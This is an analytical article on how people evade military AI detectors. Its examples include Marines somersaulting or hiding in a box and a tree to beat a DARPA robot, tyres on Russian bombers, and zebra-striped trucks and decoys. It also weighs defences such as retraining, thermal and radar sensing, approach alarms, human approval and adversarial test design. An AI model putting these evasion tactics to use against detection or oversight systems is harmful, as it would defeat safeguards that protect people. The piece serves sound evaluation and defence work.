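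Anyone watching the video feed would still see a person in an engineered suit walking towards the robot. Patterns designed to look natural only make the clothes less noticeable. The box and the tree hide most of the body from humans too, but they rely on nobody wondering why a box or a tree is moving. The somersaulting Marines were easier for a human to notice than someone in a patterned shirt.

A suit therefore makes sense against a camera that nobody monitors, if the attacker knows roughly what software it runs. Some sort of cover is better if a human might glance at the screen.

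### Tyres on bombers

It is harder to tell in war than in laboratory tests whether a disguise fooled a machine or a person. A cruise missile may compare its camera's view with stored pictures in its last seconds of flight, and no human checks the result. When a drone pilot attacks a wooden gun, the disguise has fooled a person. Many current drones fall in between, because software suggests a target and an operator approves it.

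In the best-known attempt to deceive a machine, Russia laid old car tyres across the wings of its bombers. Satellite pictures from August 2023 showed them at Engels-2, an air base some 300 miles from the Ukrainian border. By October 2024 the practice had reached Olenya, a base inside the Arctic Circle, where DroneXL (2024) reported up to 20 tyres on each wing of the Tu-95MS bombers.

*Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (The War Zone, 2024) argues that the tyres were meant to deceive missiles, though some observers thought they were crude armour against drones. Ukraine had by then received Storm Shadow cruise missiles, which use an infrared camera to find their target at the end of the flight, and tyres would break up the outline used to recognise an aircraft. The article's main source is Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US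 Central Command, who said that with tyres on the wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane".

Moore offered the tyres as an unclassified example in a talk about AI and its data, and her claim was about computer vision models in general. The article treats her remark as confirmation of what the Russians intended, which goes further than she did. She didn't say that tyres had made any missile miss a bomber, and there seems to be no public account of that happening. Her claim is plausible, since aircraft seen from above all have much the same shape and the tyres disrupt it. But it doesn't show whether a Storm Shadow has the same weakness, and the people who know are unlikely to say.

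Moore was more worried about how long it takes to respond. A ground crew can put twenty tyres on each wing in an afternoon. If an army needs six months to retrain its software to recognise planes with tyres, she pointed out, the enemy can put something else on the wings the next day.

Russia has tried related tricks on ships and runways. The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* describes Black Sea Fleet warships with large areas painted black, apparently in a paint that suppresses infrared, to disguise the silhouette that a Storm Shadow missile would look for. At Engels-2, somebody painted the outlines of bombers on the tarmac. Unlike the tyres, which are meant to hide real planes from software, the outlines give it false ones to find. They might also deceive a human looking at satellite pictures, though perhaps not for long, because a painted plane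 casts no shadow. The War Zone reports no measured effect for either trick.

### Striped trucks

The wartime case that has drawn the most opinion, though perhaps not the most evidence, dates from the early summer of 2026, when Russian army trucks in occupied Ukraine began to appear in black-and-white stripes. Ukraine was then attacking supply traffic far behind the front with drones that included the Hornet, an American design. A Hornet costs $6,000 according to RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks* and about €4,000 according to Lrytas' *Kariniai sunkvežimiai virsta „zebrais“* (2026), a Lithuanian report that draws on *The Telegraph*. The developers had trained the Hornet's recognition software on thousands of hours of video of Russian equipment.

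The stripes resemble the "dazzle" paint that the Royal Navy introduced in 1917, which was meant to make it harder for someone at a periscope to judge a ship's course and speed rather than to hide the ship. A drone diving at a truck has little need for such estimates. UNIAN's *Росіяни почали фарбувати техніку "під зебру"* reports this as the main objection of Defense Express, a Ukrainian military website, which thinks the Russians copied dazzle paint without understanding its purpose.

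The objection may be weaker than it seems, since the stripes could work for a reason unrelated to periscopes. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the paint pushes the trucks "out of distribution", so that they no longer look like the software's training images. Scharre explains the Marines' success the same way. Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's military academy, agreed that patterns missing from the training data would affect a detector.

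De Cubber also gave a reason why a military detector might be easier to fool than a civilian one. Software trained to find military buses shouldn't flag school buses, so engineers have reason to keep it from generalising far beyond the vehicles it has seen. A truck that no longer looks military then falls outside the target category, as a civilian truck should. A looser detector would catch more striped trucks but put more civilians at risk on roads they share with military traffic.

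How much such deception matters depends on the operator. A spokesman for Brave1, the Ukrainian government's programme for battlefield technology, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises a strike. With the Hornet, software may flag an object, an operator selects it, and the drone flies into it without further help. Stripes could reduce the number of trucks that the software flags, but they would be very unlikely to stop an operator from recognising a truck.

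The dazzle stripes painted on Russian trucks may even help the enemy find the trucks. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, notes that the painted trucks are far more conspicuous to people than plain green ones. He adds that engineers could train a drone to look for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them and any vehicle with them is Russian.

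Suppose, for illustration, that the software flags 80% of plain trucks but only 30% of striped ones, and that an operator watching the same video notices striped trucks more often than plain ones. If the software detects a truck with probability $s$ and the operator independently detects it with probability $h$, the chance that at least one of them detects it is $1-(1-s)(1-h)$.

| Who is watching the video | Plain truck found | Striped truck found |
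|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 80% | 30% |
| An operator with several drones, who notices 30% of plain trucks and 60% of striped ones | 86% | 72% |
| An operator with one drone, who notices 60% of plain trucks and 90% of striped ones | 92% | 93% |

Paint that works well against the software alone can be useless, or slightly harmful, when an operator is paying attention. The paint would be more useful if Ukraine gave each operator more drones to supervise, which the Hornet's design seems to allow.

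The paint probably helps even less in the last stage of an attack. Jamming often cuts the operator's link as a drone closes in, so software has to follow the target by itself. A Russian military blogger quoted in iDNES.cz's *Rusové nasadili na frontě „zebrovozy“. Věří, že kamufláž je ochrání před drony* doubted that black and white stripes against earth and vegetation would confuse such software. High contrast normally makes an object easier to follow. Another Russian channel mocked the paint as useful only if the trucks drove among a herd of zebras.

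Defense Express pointed out that an operator using a thermal camera might not notice the stripes at all. A comment published by the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, in *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), is more cautious. It says the effect depends on the sensors and algorithms, on how the drone combines ordinary and thermal cameras, and on whether the paint also reduces a truck's heat signature.

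None of these people had data on strikes against painted trucks. The open-source group Tochnyi counted 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May 2026, according to Lrytas, but the paint appeared only around the end of that month. Testing whether the paint works would require comparing the loss rates of striped and plain trucks on the same roads in the same weeks, and nobody has published that comparison.

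There is equally little evidence that the drones' software works despite the paint. Brave1's spokesman said that Ukraine keeps adapting to Russian camouflage but refused to give specifics. The closest results come from tests on people. The random patch in the 2019 experiment reduced YOLOv2's detections by only 13%, and the Dutch detector found a man in a woodland camouflage suit in most frames of a film. An arbitrary pattern may therefore be less effective than people expect. However, the random blotches in the Dutch study lowered the detector's scores considerably when they covered the whole suit, and the stripes cover most of a truck, including its wheels.

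The Russians may not have needed good evidence. If painting a truck costs $c$, the truck and its load are worth $V$, and the paint lowers the chance of losing it by $\Delta p$, the paint pays for itself when

$$c < \Delta p \cdot V$$

If paint and labour cost $200 and a truck costs $60,000 (both invented figures), the stripes have to save one truck in 300 to break even. An army that is losing trucks every day might reasonably try that on a hunch. But if the stripes attract attention, $\Delta p$ can be negative, meaning that painted trucks are more likely to be lost, and painting them would not be worthwhile even if it were free.

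Thermal cloaks can backfire in a similar way. They hide a soldier's warmth from a thermal camera, but if the cloak's outer surface is colder than the ground behind it, the camera shows a dark patch the size of a man. An operator who knew what to look for would probably spot that more easily than a soldier lying still among warm rocks. There seem to be no good public figures on how often such cloaks have worked in Ukraine.

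### Dummies and decoys

By November 2026 the Russians were also setting out decoys for Ukrainian drones. UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territries* (2026) describes pickup trucks parked beside roads with uniformed, helmeted mannequins and mock machine guns, made to look like the mobile teams that shoot at drones. According to UA.News' *Occupiers are placing dummy machine-gunners on old cars to distract Ukrainian drones* (2026), the vehicles no longer run.

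The Marines tried to make a detector miss people, whereas a mannequin causes false alarms. Causing false alarms is probably easier, because a dummy with a uniform and helmet is designed to look like a soldier, and a detector trained on pictures of soldiers should give it a high score.

The dummies seem like a good trade for the Russians if they work. Suppose a road has 10 real gun trucks and 30 dummies, and the drones can't tell them apart. Three quarters of the drones would then hit dummies, and each time the Russians would lose a broken-down pickup and some clothes. At $6,000 per drone, Ukraine would spend $24,000 for every hit on a real truck, up from $6,000.

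A human operator could again see through the deception by noticing that a gunner hasn't moved for ten minutes or that the truck gives off no heat. UNN says there is no reliable data on whether the dummies work. Its account is third-hand, citing *The Moscow Times*, which cites Russian and Ukrainian monitoring channels. Nobody has shown that the Russians built the dummies to deceive software, and a tired drone pilot looking at a grainy picture might be fooled just as easily.

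The evidence for decoy drones is stronger, but they deceive a different target. Euromaidan Press' *Russians discover Ukraine uses decoy drones, just like them* (2025) describes the Gerbera, a Russian plywood and foam imitation of the Shahed attack drone. Russia sends it alongside real Shaheds to keep Ukrainian air defences busy. Two Ukrainian military sources confirmed that Ukraine also uses decoys. The Russians fire at them, and real drones fly past while the Russians reload.

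Decoy drones work without any mistake in image recognition. An air-defence crew that sees something the size and speed of an attack drone may have to shoot at it even if they suspect a decoy, because ignoring a real one could leave a refinery on fire. The sources who say the method works are on the side that uses it, and they gave no figures. Still, the method doesn't rely on a gap in training data, so new training pictures alone wouldn't stop it.

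Decoys also have to improve as the enemy's sensors do. According to The War Zone, General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, said in 2024 that nobody would mistake an inflatable F-35 for a real one any more. A convincing decoy has to imitate a plane's signature and the routine activity around it. Such a decoy would cost much more than a cardboard box, and enemy analysts might still recognize it as a fake.

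## Would more training data or more sensors have caught them?

Retraining the detector on the seventh day's pictures would probably have helped it catch other somersaulting Marines. It would have helped much less with the box and the tree. A radar, or a simple alarm for anything approaching, would have had a better chance against all three tricks, but on a busy street either could have raised more false alarms than a squad would tolerate.

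### Retraining on the seventh day

Suppose the DARPA team had recorded the contest, had annotators mark the Marines in every frame, and retrained the detector. The somersaults are the easy case because annotators can see that a tumbling man is a person, and that label will still be correct the next time someone tumbles.

A five-minute video of two Marines rolling toward the robot would contain thousands of frames, but they would all show the same two men on the same road. Filming twenty Marines for 15 seconds each would yield just as many frames and cover far more body shapes, angles and ways of rolling.

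Experiments on posture suggest that more training data would help, but only partly. Kramer and colleagues' detectors had people lying down in their training data, but still did much worse on them than on people walking. Adding poses can also cause more false alarms, as it did when Cao retrained YOLO11m partly on rotated pictures.

The box is harder, because the annotators have to decide what to call it. If they mark it as a person, and every box in the footage has Marines inside, the detector will learn to report boxes. The team could correct this by adding pictures of empty boxes. But if the empty and occupied boxes look the same, training pushes the score for both towards the share of boxes in the training data that were occupied:

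$$\text{score} \approx \frac{n_{\text{occupied}}}{n_{\text{occupied}} + n_{\text{empty}}}$$

With ten occupied boxes, the score is about 0.5 if there are ten empty ones and about 0.001 if there are 9,990. The team's choice of how many empty boxes to photograph would in effect set the score, and no choice would let the robot tell boxes hiding Marines from empty ones.

Retraining on short video clips would work better. Empty boxes seldom travel along a road, so the detector could learn that a moving box probably has someone in it. The team would also need clips of boxes blowing in the wind, or the detector would report those too.

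The Marine disguised as a fir tree is an intermediate case. Annotators could label his smile, hands and boots wherever they were visible, which might help at close range. If they labeled the whole tree as a person, the squad would start getting false alerts about real fir trees.

### The next disguise

Retraining mainly helps a detector find people whose tactics resemble those in the new pictures, and an opponent can change tactics. Suppose a detector finds 99% of walkers, 20% of tumblers and 30% of people crawling under a blanket. Retraining raises the figure for tumblers to 90% but doesn't change the other two. An opponent who knows this will switch from tumbling to crawling under a blanket, so the detector's chance of finding him rises only from 20% to 30%.

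It therefore matters how far robustness to familiar tricks carries over to new ones, and the evidence is mixed. Kramer and colleagues' detectors failed on people lying down when their training data included none, but the downloaded YOLO11m detected people in yoga poses well after learning mostly from upright people. The yoga result suggests that broad training data prepare a detector for new poses better than a list of known tricks does. Neither result is much evidence about whether a detector would find someone hiding behind a new object.

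### What GARD tried to do

DARPA faced a similar problem with patterns designed to fool AI. When it announced its Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) programme, DARPA (2019) said existing defences protected against specific attacks that their designers had defined in advance. It gave the example of a stop sign with small visual changes that a self-driving car's software misread as a 45 mph speed limit, though any human would still have understood the sign.

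DARPA's programme page, *GARD*, sets out the more ambitious aim of developing defences against broad categories of attack. It also states that researchers often measured robustness in simplistic ways that might have little to do with security. GARD would instead test defences in scenarios. The call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD)*, asked for theory and evaluation methods as well as new algorithms.

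Much of GARD's output consists of tools for other researchers. One is Armory, a virtual testbed where they can run the same attacks against different defences. Users can alter its scenarios to check that a defence gives repeatable results across a range of attacks (DARPA, 2021). Armory draws on the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that began outside the programme. The library covers attacks that alter a system's input (evasion), tamper with its training data, copy the model or extract information about the data used to train it. GARD's researchers also produced APRICOT, a dataset for studying how well printed adversarial patches work on detectors in the real world.

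It is harder to tell how well the defences work. Matt Turek, deputy director of the DARPA office that ran GARD, said at a think-tank event, transcribed in CSIS's *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024), that the programme had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against both physical attacks and added noise. Such defences could be better than the alternatives and still work poorly. Neither Turek nor DARPA's programme page gives success rates. Turek said DARPA passed some of the tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which can adapt them to military systems. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) also reports the handover.

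GARD's tools might have helped the Squad X team think about deception, but its defences would probably not have found the Marines. Turek's examples are noise added to sensor data and a sticker that makes software mistake a tank for a school bus. In both cases the tank or the person is still in the picture, so a defence can try to remove or ignore the disturbance. Marines inside a closed cardboard box are hidden from the camera, so removing a disturbance from the picture would not reveal them.

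### Heat

A different sensor might capture information that an ordinary camera misses. The benefit would depend on physics as well as software. Rough estimates are possible even though nobody has said which sensors the robot carried.

A thermal imager records the infrared radiation that surfaces give off, and warmer surfaces give off more. It can't look through cardboard, so it measures the temperature of the box's outer surface. Two men inside would gradually warm that surface. If they give off heat at a rate $P$, the box has an outer area $A$, and each square metre loses $h$ watts for every degree it is warmer than the air, the box settles at about

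$$\Delta T \approx \frac{P}{hA}$$

degrees above the air temperature. Two men shuffling along might give off 400 watts between them. A box 1.2 metres long, a metre wide and a metre high, with no bottom, has an area of 5.6 square metres. In still air $h$ is roughly 10, which gives a rise of about 7°C. In a breeze $h$ might be 25, and the rise falls to about 3°C. Some warm air would escape under the rim, so the real figures would be lower.

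An ordinary thermal imager can distinguish differences of about a tenth of a degree, so even one degree is enough. Cardboard is light, so it would warm up within a few minutes. A box warmer than everything around it would look odd at night, but it might not on a sunny day, because sunlight can heat an empty box by 10°C or more.

Branches let some radiation through. If gaps make up a fifth of the tree's outline and the Marine's clothes are 8°C warmer than the needles, the tree looks about 1.6°C warmer than needles alone from far away, where each pixel blends needles and clothing. Closer up, the imager would show his face and hands as bright patches. Thermal imaging would therefore probably have exposed the tree more easily than the box.

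The two somersaulting Marines would have stood out most, as warm bodies on a cooler road. But their shape would still have been wrong for a detector trained on people walking.

### Radar and sound

Radar measures how far away an object is and how fast it is approaching. Car radars work from behind plastic bumpers, and dry cardboard is not much of an obstacle either. Suppose, pessimistically, that the box stopped half the radar's energy on the way in and half of the echo on the way out. A quarter would be left. The strength of an echo falls with the fourth power of distance, so the range at which the radar could still pick up the Marines would shrink by a factor of

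$$0.25^{1/4} \approx 0.71$$

A radar that could detect two men at 300 metres in the open would detect them inside the box at about 210 metres. Wet cardboard would absorb more, because water absorbs radar waves. A fresh fir contains plenty of water too, so it might hide the man's body from some radars, but the tree itself would return an echo.

The radar finds the approach speed, $v$, from the Doppler effect, a change in the frequency of the echo:

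$$f_{\text{shift}} = \frac{2 v f_0}{c}$$

Here $f_0$ is the radar's frequency and $c$ is the speed of light. For a 24-gigahertz radar, a box approaching at half a metre a second shifts the echo by 80 hertz, while a stationary box doesn't shift it. A growing tree swaying in the wind gives a shift that swings back and forth around zero, but a tree carried toward the radar gives one that averages above zero. Radar would therefore have had a good chance of noticing all three approaches, including the somersaults.

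Recognising the approaching objects as people would be harder. A walker's arms and legs swing at a characteristic range of speeds around that of the body. A man rolling forward at one metre a second, with a full turn every two metres, produces a different range, because his head and boots move at anything from about 0.6 metres a second backwards to 2.6 forwards. Software that had learned only the pattern of walking might not recognise him as a person, just as an image detector might not.

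Moving slowly also helps against radar. A radar that measures for a tenth of a second at 24 gigahertz can't distinguish speeds that differ by less than about 0.06 metres a second. The echo from a Marine who crept more slowly than that could blend into the echo from the ground, at least until the radar compared his distance over several minutes. At 0.05 metres a second, he would need about 100 minutes to cover 300 metres.

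Microphones would have helped only if the Marines kept giggling. In open air, a sound loses about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. A giggle of 60 decibels at one metre would fall to about 30 at 30 metres, roughly the background level of a quiet night in the country, and to 10 at 300 metres. A microphone might pick it up near the end of the approach if the robot's own fans were quiet. The acoustic sensors that Root described for Squad X located gunfire, which is far louder. Daytime street noise would drown out the sound of rustling branches and somersaults.

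### A camera that looks for clothes

Since a person's outline can change so much, one alternative is to detect clothing instead, as HitoMi-Cam does, a camera that Ono built at Fujifilm in 2025. Cotton, polyester and wool reflect light differently from most backgrounds, particularly in the near infrared, just beyond what the eye can see, and their colour spectrum stays the same when the wearer changes posture. The camera has four lenses, with filters for three visible bands of light and one at the edge of the infrared. A very small neural network then classifies each pixel as clothing or something else, without using the neighbouring pixels.

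Ono compared the camera with several conventional detectors on three small sets of pictures. The table gives average precision for HitoMi-Cam and three versions of YOLOv5, from smallest to largest, and their speed on the same pocket-sized computer.

| Detector | Ordinary scenes | Simulated rescue | Man on a swing | Frames a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HitoMi-Cam | 34.0 | 93.5 | 95.7 | 23.2 |
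| YOLOv5n | 86.4 | 50.6 | 76.2 | 4.7 |
| YOLOv5l | 96.8 | 53.8 | 97.0 | 0.6 |
| YOLOv5x | 97.8 | 53.6 | 97.6 | 0.4 |

The rescue result is less impressive than it looks, because the scene contained no people. Ono laid clothes on the ground among plants and blue tarpaulins, wet some of the clothes, and photographed them from above. The YOLO models often labelled the clothes as something other than a person, such as a dog or a kite. Ono acknowledges that finding a "person" there was unusually hard for any detector that relies on shape. A model that didn't label an empty shirt as a person was also arguably right.

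The swing is closer to a somersault. Ono filmed himself in 300 frames of fast movement and extreme poses. HitoMi-Cam did far better than the smallest YOLO model but slightly worse than the larger ones. Its advantage there was speed, since the largest model took almost three seconds per frame on that computer.

HitoMi-Cam did badly on ordinary scenes. It sometimes marked only a person's shirt or trousers, or merged people standing close together into one. A squad might tolerate these errors because it would still get an alert. But the camera also missed some people entirely because their clothes reflected light much as the background did, which would matter more to a squad.

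All this evidence comes from 1,660 frames that one author collected and annotated. He also chose which of the network's 42 training runs to test, so a typical run might do worse. Before filming each scene, he photographed a white plate to correct for the light, which would be inconvenient on patrol.

HitoMi-Cam might have trouble detecting a Marine on grass, though less on a bare road. Ono's network learned from 84 common types of clothing, but makers of combat uniforms generally choose dyes that reflect near-infrared light much as vegetation does. Its image was also only 253 pixels wide. With a 60-degree view, a tumbling man 0.8 metres tall would be about 6 pixels high at 30 metres. Branches would hide much of him, and the cardboard box would hide him completely.

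### Why another sensor may repeat the mistake

Engineers often combine an ordinary camera with a thermal imager, a form of sensor fusion. Ono points out that many such systems merge the two images and then pass the result to a neural network that still looks for human shapes. The thermal image makes a body stand out from a dark background, but a network that has never learned what a tumbling body looks like may fail to recognize one even in a very clear picture.

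Kramer and colleagues' results fit this argument well. When the training data left out people lying down, detectors that combined lidar with colour and thermal cameras failed on them about as badly as lidar alone. The extra sensors added information, but training hadn't taught the detectors to use it for that pose.

A safer arrangement is to let each sensor raise an alarm by itself. If a camera misses a share $m_1$ of approaches and a radar misses $m_2$, and their errors are independent, both miss a share

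$$m = m_1 m_2$$

If the camera misses 80% of tumblers and every closed box, while the radar misses 10% of anything that approaches, together they miss 8% of tumblers and 10% of boxes. The squad also gets more false alarms, because it now receives those of both sensors.

### An alarm for anything that comes closer

The robot could also have done without recognising people. It was parked, so software could have followed every moving object and raised an alarm if one kept approaching, whatever it looked like. This doesn't even require a radar. An object's height in a camera image grows as it gets nearer, and dividing the height by the rate at which it grows gives the time until arrival:

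$$t = \frac{h}{dh/dt}$$

A box 10 metres away and approaching at half a metre a second would reach the robot in 20 seconds. The same calculation works for a tree or a somersaulting Marine, although the Marine's height changes with every roll, so the software would have to average over several seconds. If the robot is also moving, everything ahead seems to approach, and the software must first subtract the robot's own motion.

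The trouble is that harmless things approach as well. Suppose 60 harmless moving objects, such as cars, dogs and plastic bags, pass the robot every hour. If 30% of them come closer for long enough to trigger the alarm, the squad gets

$$60 \times 0.30 = 18$$

false alarms an hour. A person detector that mistakes 2% of the same objects for people gives only

$$60 \times 0.02 = 1.2$$

Over an eight-hour night, the approach alarm would raise 144 false alarms and the person detector about 10. If each takes 20 seconds to check, the squad would spend six minutes of every hour on the approach alarm and 24 seconds on the person detector. The bigger problem may be that people who rarely find a real target become less willing to report one.

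A squad could reduce false alarms by ignoring everything more than 30 metres away. If only 5% of harmless objects then set off the alarm, there would be three false alarms an hour. The squad would still have some warning of a shuffling box, but only five seconds' warning of a man sprinting at six metres a second. On a closed road at night, where perhaps two harmless objects pass in an hour, even the broadest rule would cause few false alarms. But an enemy who worked out the rule could send stray dogs or empty boxes down the road until someone switched the alarm off.

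### Flagging the unfamiliar

Other methods try to warn that a picture is unlike the training data. A neural network turns each picture into a list of numbers, $z$, before it gives a score. Engineers can record the average list, $\mu$, for familiar pictures and how the numbers usually vary around it, $\Sigma$. They then measure how far a new picture lies from the average, relative to that usual variation:

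$$D = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu)}$$

If $D$ is above a chosen limit, the system alerts a human to check. A tumbling Marine's $D$ might well exceed the limit, because nobody had tumbled in the first six days. But a network that has learned only to separate upright people from background may turn a tumbling man into numbers similar to those for ordinary background, giving him a low $D$ as well as a low score.

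More training data would probably have done little to expose the fir tree, since firs or similar trees were probably in the data already. The tree was odd because it stood in the road where there had been none a minute before. A parked robot can detect this by comparing its current picture with an earlier one of the same place. The comparison would also reveal the box, but it would pick up moving shadows, litter and newly parked cars too.

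The usefulness of this method also depends on where the limit is set. Researchers often report results at a setting that accepts 95% of familiar pictures. At ten frames a second, a camera records 36,000 frames an hour, and rejecting 5% of them would produce 1,800 warnings. Software could merge the many consecutive warnings that have the same cause, but a squad would still need a limit that rejects far fewer familiar pictures than the one used in research papers. That limit would also let more strange things through.

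### Human approval in the RACER trial

Many military systems leave the decision to fire to a human. This protects well against shooting at a false alarm, but it doesn't help when the machine fails to detect someone.

A recent DARPA trial shows how the work can be divided. On 15 October 2026, four driverless vehicles searched for targets on a range at Fort Knox, Kentucky. They came from RACER, a programme for autonomous off-road driving. In January, DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026) had described the programme as nearing its end. *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets* (Campbell and Slayton, 2026) reports that US European Command had asked for the demonstration. The command wanted to know whether such vehicles could go ahead of American troops and locate enemy forces, which is close to the role Squad X intended for its robots.

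The Army published its own account a week later, an article by Eric Pilgrim, which OKDIARIO relays in *Cuatro vehículos autónomos de DARPA buscan objetivos solos en Fort Knox*. A simulated warning from satellite images started the exercise, and an operator sent the four vehicles to investigate. One drove up a hill while the other three waited. Halfway up, it detected a possible target and stopped for instructions. Two more came forward to cover it, and a simulated rocket then hit a target about 300 yards away.

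The vehicles moved and detected targets by themselves, but "they don't pull the trigger until a human says pull the trigger," Jason Gregory, a technical adviser at DARPA, said in Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*. According to OKDIARIO, the operator received a cropped image of each detection.

A cropped image is quick to check, and an operator can throw out a rock or a civilian car in a second or two. But there is no cropped image of a Marine whom the detector has scored as background. If the detector reports a share $r$ of the people present and the operator correctly approves a share $a$ of those reports, the whole system finds

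$$\text{recall} = r \times a$$

which can never exceed $r$. If ten people approach and the vehicles report six, a perfect operator confirms six. At the traffic circle $r$ was zero, so an operator who saw only the robot's reports would have had nothing to approve or reject.

Human approval can still help indirectly. If an operator checks each detection before the system fires a rocket, engineers can tolerate more false alarms and set a lower confidence threshold. The detector will then report some people it would otherwise have missed. An operator who also watched the full video might notice a person walking in a tree disguise without the detector's help. The RACER operators followed the vehicles' movements and communications from a control room, but it's unclear from the published accounts how much of the surrounding scene they could see.

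They also don't give the number of targets that the vehicles found or missed, or mention anyone trying to hide from the robots. One Army photograph shows a damaged mock enemy vehicle. DARPA plans another trial in December to collect soldiers' opinions, which Gregory values because soldiers are honest about equipment.

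## How should friendly troops test a military detector?

Troops testing a detector should be free to choose their own tactics, and some of them should walk normally, without trying to evade it. Marines in the DARPA contest chose their own tactics, but no one has reported that any of them walked normally. Pentagon rules published since then call for several things the contest lacked. But by January 2026, the office that oversees such tests had about half the civilian posts it had in May 2025.

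### What the game found

For six days the Marines had no reason to hide. If the robot recorded ten frames a second for eight hours a day, the team collected about 1.7 million frames, possibly none of which showed a person upside down. Another week of walking would have added more frames, but probably none of a Marine doing a somersault.

On the seventh day, the Marines were trying to win a contest. It was free play, a test in which the opposing side chooses its own tactics instead of following a script. A script could have included only the evasions the DARPA team had already thought of. If the team had thought of somersaults, it would probably have recorded some during training.

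The test succeeded because, with about a day's effort, it exposed a serious weakness in the robot before any squad relied on it. If the exercise had ended on the sixth day with a demonstration of the robot detecting walkers, everyone might have been satisfied with it. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) warns that an AI model could reach level 7 on the Pentagon's nine-level readiness scale, a prototype working in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data.

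The game also measured whether a Marine touched the robot, which is something a squad cares about. CNAS (2025) cautions that technical measures of an AI system may not track its performance in operations. Recall calculated frame by frame is one such measure. Whether a Marine touched the robot is much closer to what matters, and testers can record it without drawing boxes on images.

The test's value depends on what happened afterwards. DARPA's spokesperson described a harder environment for the next experiment, but that wouldn't necessarily make the opponent more inventive. Nobody has said whether anyone tried hiding under a box or somersaulting again.

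### A better seventh day

A control group would have been the most useful addition to the test, to rule out faults such as a misaligned camera. Some Marines should have walked up normally, mixed in random order with the others, so that both groups faced the same conditions.

Walkers are also a cheap way to get clearer results. Say three separate disguises all succeed and the robot detects all eight walkers. If disguise made no difference and the robot was going to miss three of the 11 approaches anyway, the chance that it would miss exactly the disguised ones is

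$$\frac{1}{\binom{11}{3}} = \frac{1}{165}$$

or about 0.6%. With only three walkers it would be 1 in 20.

The team should save the video and the score of every candidate box, including those below the confidence threshold, so that engineers can work out how the detector would have performed at any other threshold. If the score for the man behind the tree peaked at 0.45 against a threshold of 0.5, the detector might have caught him with a slightly lower threshold. A peak of 0.02 would point to a much deeper problem.

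The team should also run the robot for many hours with nobody trying to reach it and count the false alarms. If false alarms occur at random and the robot raises none in $T$ hours, the 95% upper limit on their rate is about $3/T$ per hour, because $e^{-3} \approx 0.05$. Eight hours without a false alarm is therefore compatible with an average of one every two hours and 40 minutes.

Testers could compare the robot's score with those of human observers. One observer could stand guard beside the robot while another watches its video in a separate room, without sound. If the person watching the video notices a box creeping closer but the detector misses it, the camera captured enough information and the software failed to use it. If only the observer beside the robot notices, the team may need a better sensor. Neither observer should know when anyone will approach, and no one should approach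 for most of the watch, since people miss more targets when targets are rare.

Testing the detector with several teams that can't see each other's attempts would be better than using one squad, whose members can copy what worked. One team might spend the week supplying training data, as the Marines did, while another is told only that the robot detects people. Comparing their results would show how much the inside knowledge helped.

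A prize for touching the robot encourages everyone to repeat the first trick that works. The organisers could pay a larger prize for the first success with a tactic nobody has tried. They would need a rule for what counts as new, so that a repainted box doesn't qualify as a new tactic.

After the engineers change the detector, troops should repeat the old tactics to check the repair. Other troops should then try tactics the engineers haven't seen. The retest should also include people walking normally and hours with nobody present, in case the repair lowered recall on ordinary people or raised the number of false alarms.

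### How many tactics were left?

When to stop testing is a harder question. The Good-Turing estimate gives a rough answer from the tactics already seen. I. J. Good published it in 1953, building on an idea that Alan Turing had during their wartime codebreaking, and ecologists use it to estimate how many animals belong to species they haven't yet recorded. If $N$ is the number of attempts so far and $N_1$ is the number of tactics that appeared exactly once, then

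$$P(\text{next attempt uses an unseen tactic}) \approx \frac{N_1}{N}$$

To see why, we can compare each attempt with all the others. An attempt would have been a surprise if no other attempt used its tactic, and the share of such attempts is $N_1/N$. If the next attempt resembles the earlier ones, it should be a surprise about as often.

Of the Marines' three known tactics, only the tree appeared once, so the estimate depends on the three undescribed attempts.

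| What the other three Marines might have done | Tactics seen once | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Three different new tactics | 4 | 4/8 = 50% |
| Two shared a new tactic, one used another | 2 | 2/8 = 25% |
| All three somersaulted | 1 | 1/8 = 13% |
| One used a tree, two somersaulted | 0 | 0/8 = 0% |

The pairs complicate the estimate further, because each pair probably made a single choice. If we count choices instead of Marines, each of the three described tactics appeared once, so the estimate is 3/3, or 100%. If the other three Marines chose separately and each copied a different one of those tactics, every tactic appeared twice and the estimate is 0/6, or 0%. So the Marines' results are compatible with any chance from 0% to 100% that the next attempt would have used a new tactic.

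A larger test would narrow this down, but slowly. If six tactics appeared once and five appeared twice in 40 independent attempts, the estimate would be 6/40, or 15%. A standard approximation gives a 95% margin of about 19 percentage points either way, so the true figure could be anywhere from near zero to about a third.

The estimate doesn't show whether an unseen tactic would succeed. To estimate the chance that the next attempt will be both new and successful, the team can divide the number of one-off tactics that got through by the total number of attempts. Both estimates assume that future opponents will choose tactics the way the troops did. Rewarding troops for new tactics produces more one-offs and raises the figure, which then describes soldiers with a reason to be inventive, while an enemy who finds a trick that works can keep using it.

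### What the Pentagon asks for

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect in December 2024, covers operational testing, which checks whether a system works in realistic conditions, and live fire testing, which checks how well it survives attack and how lethal it is. The manual applies to AI systems that the military is acquiring, so it probably wouldn't have covered an early DARPA prototype.

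Several of its requirements would have helped at the traffic circle. Test plans must include precision as well as recall, so testers can't ignore false alarms. Testers must document unexpected outcomes and keep a test set that shares no examples with the training data and that the developers never see. The test set should include examples unlike the training data, and testers should enlarge it over time.

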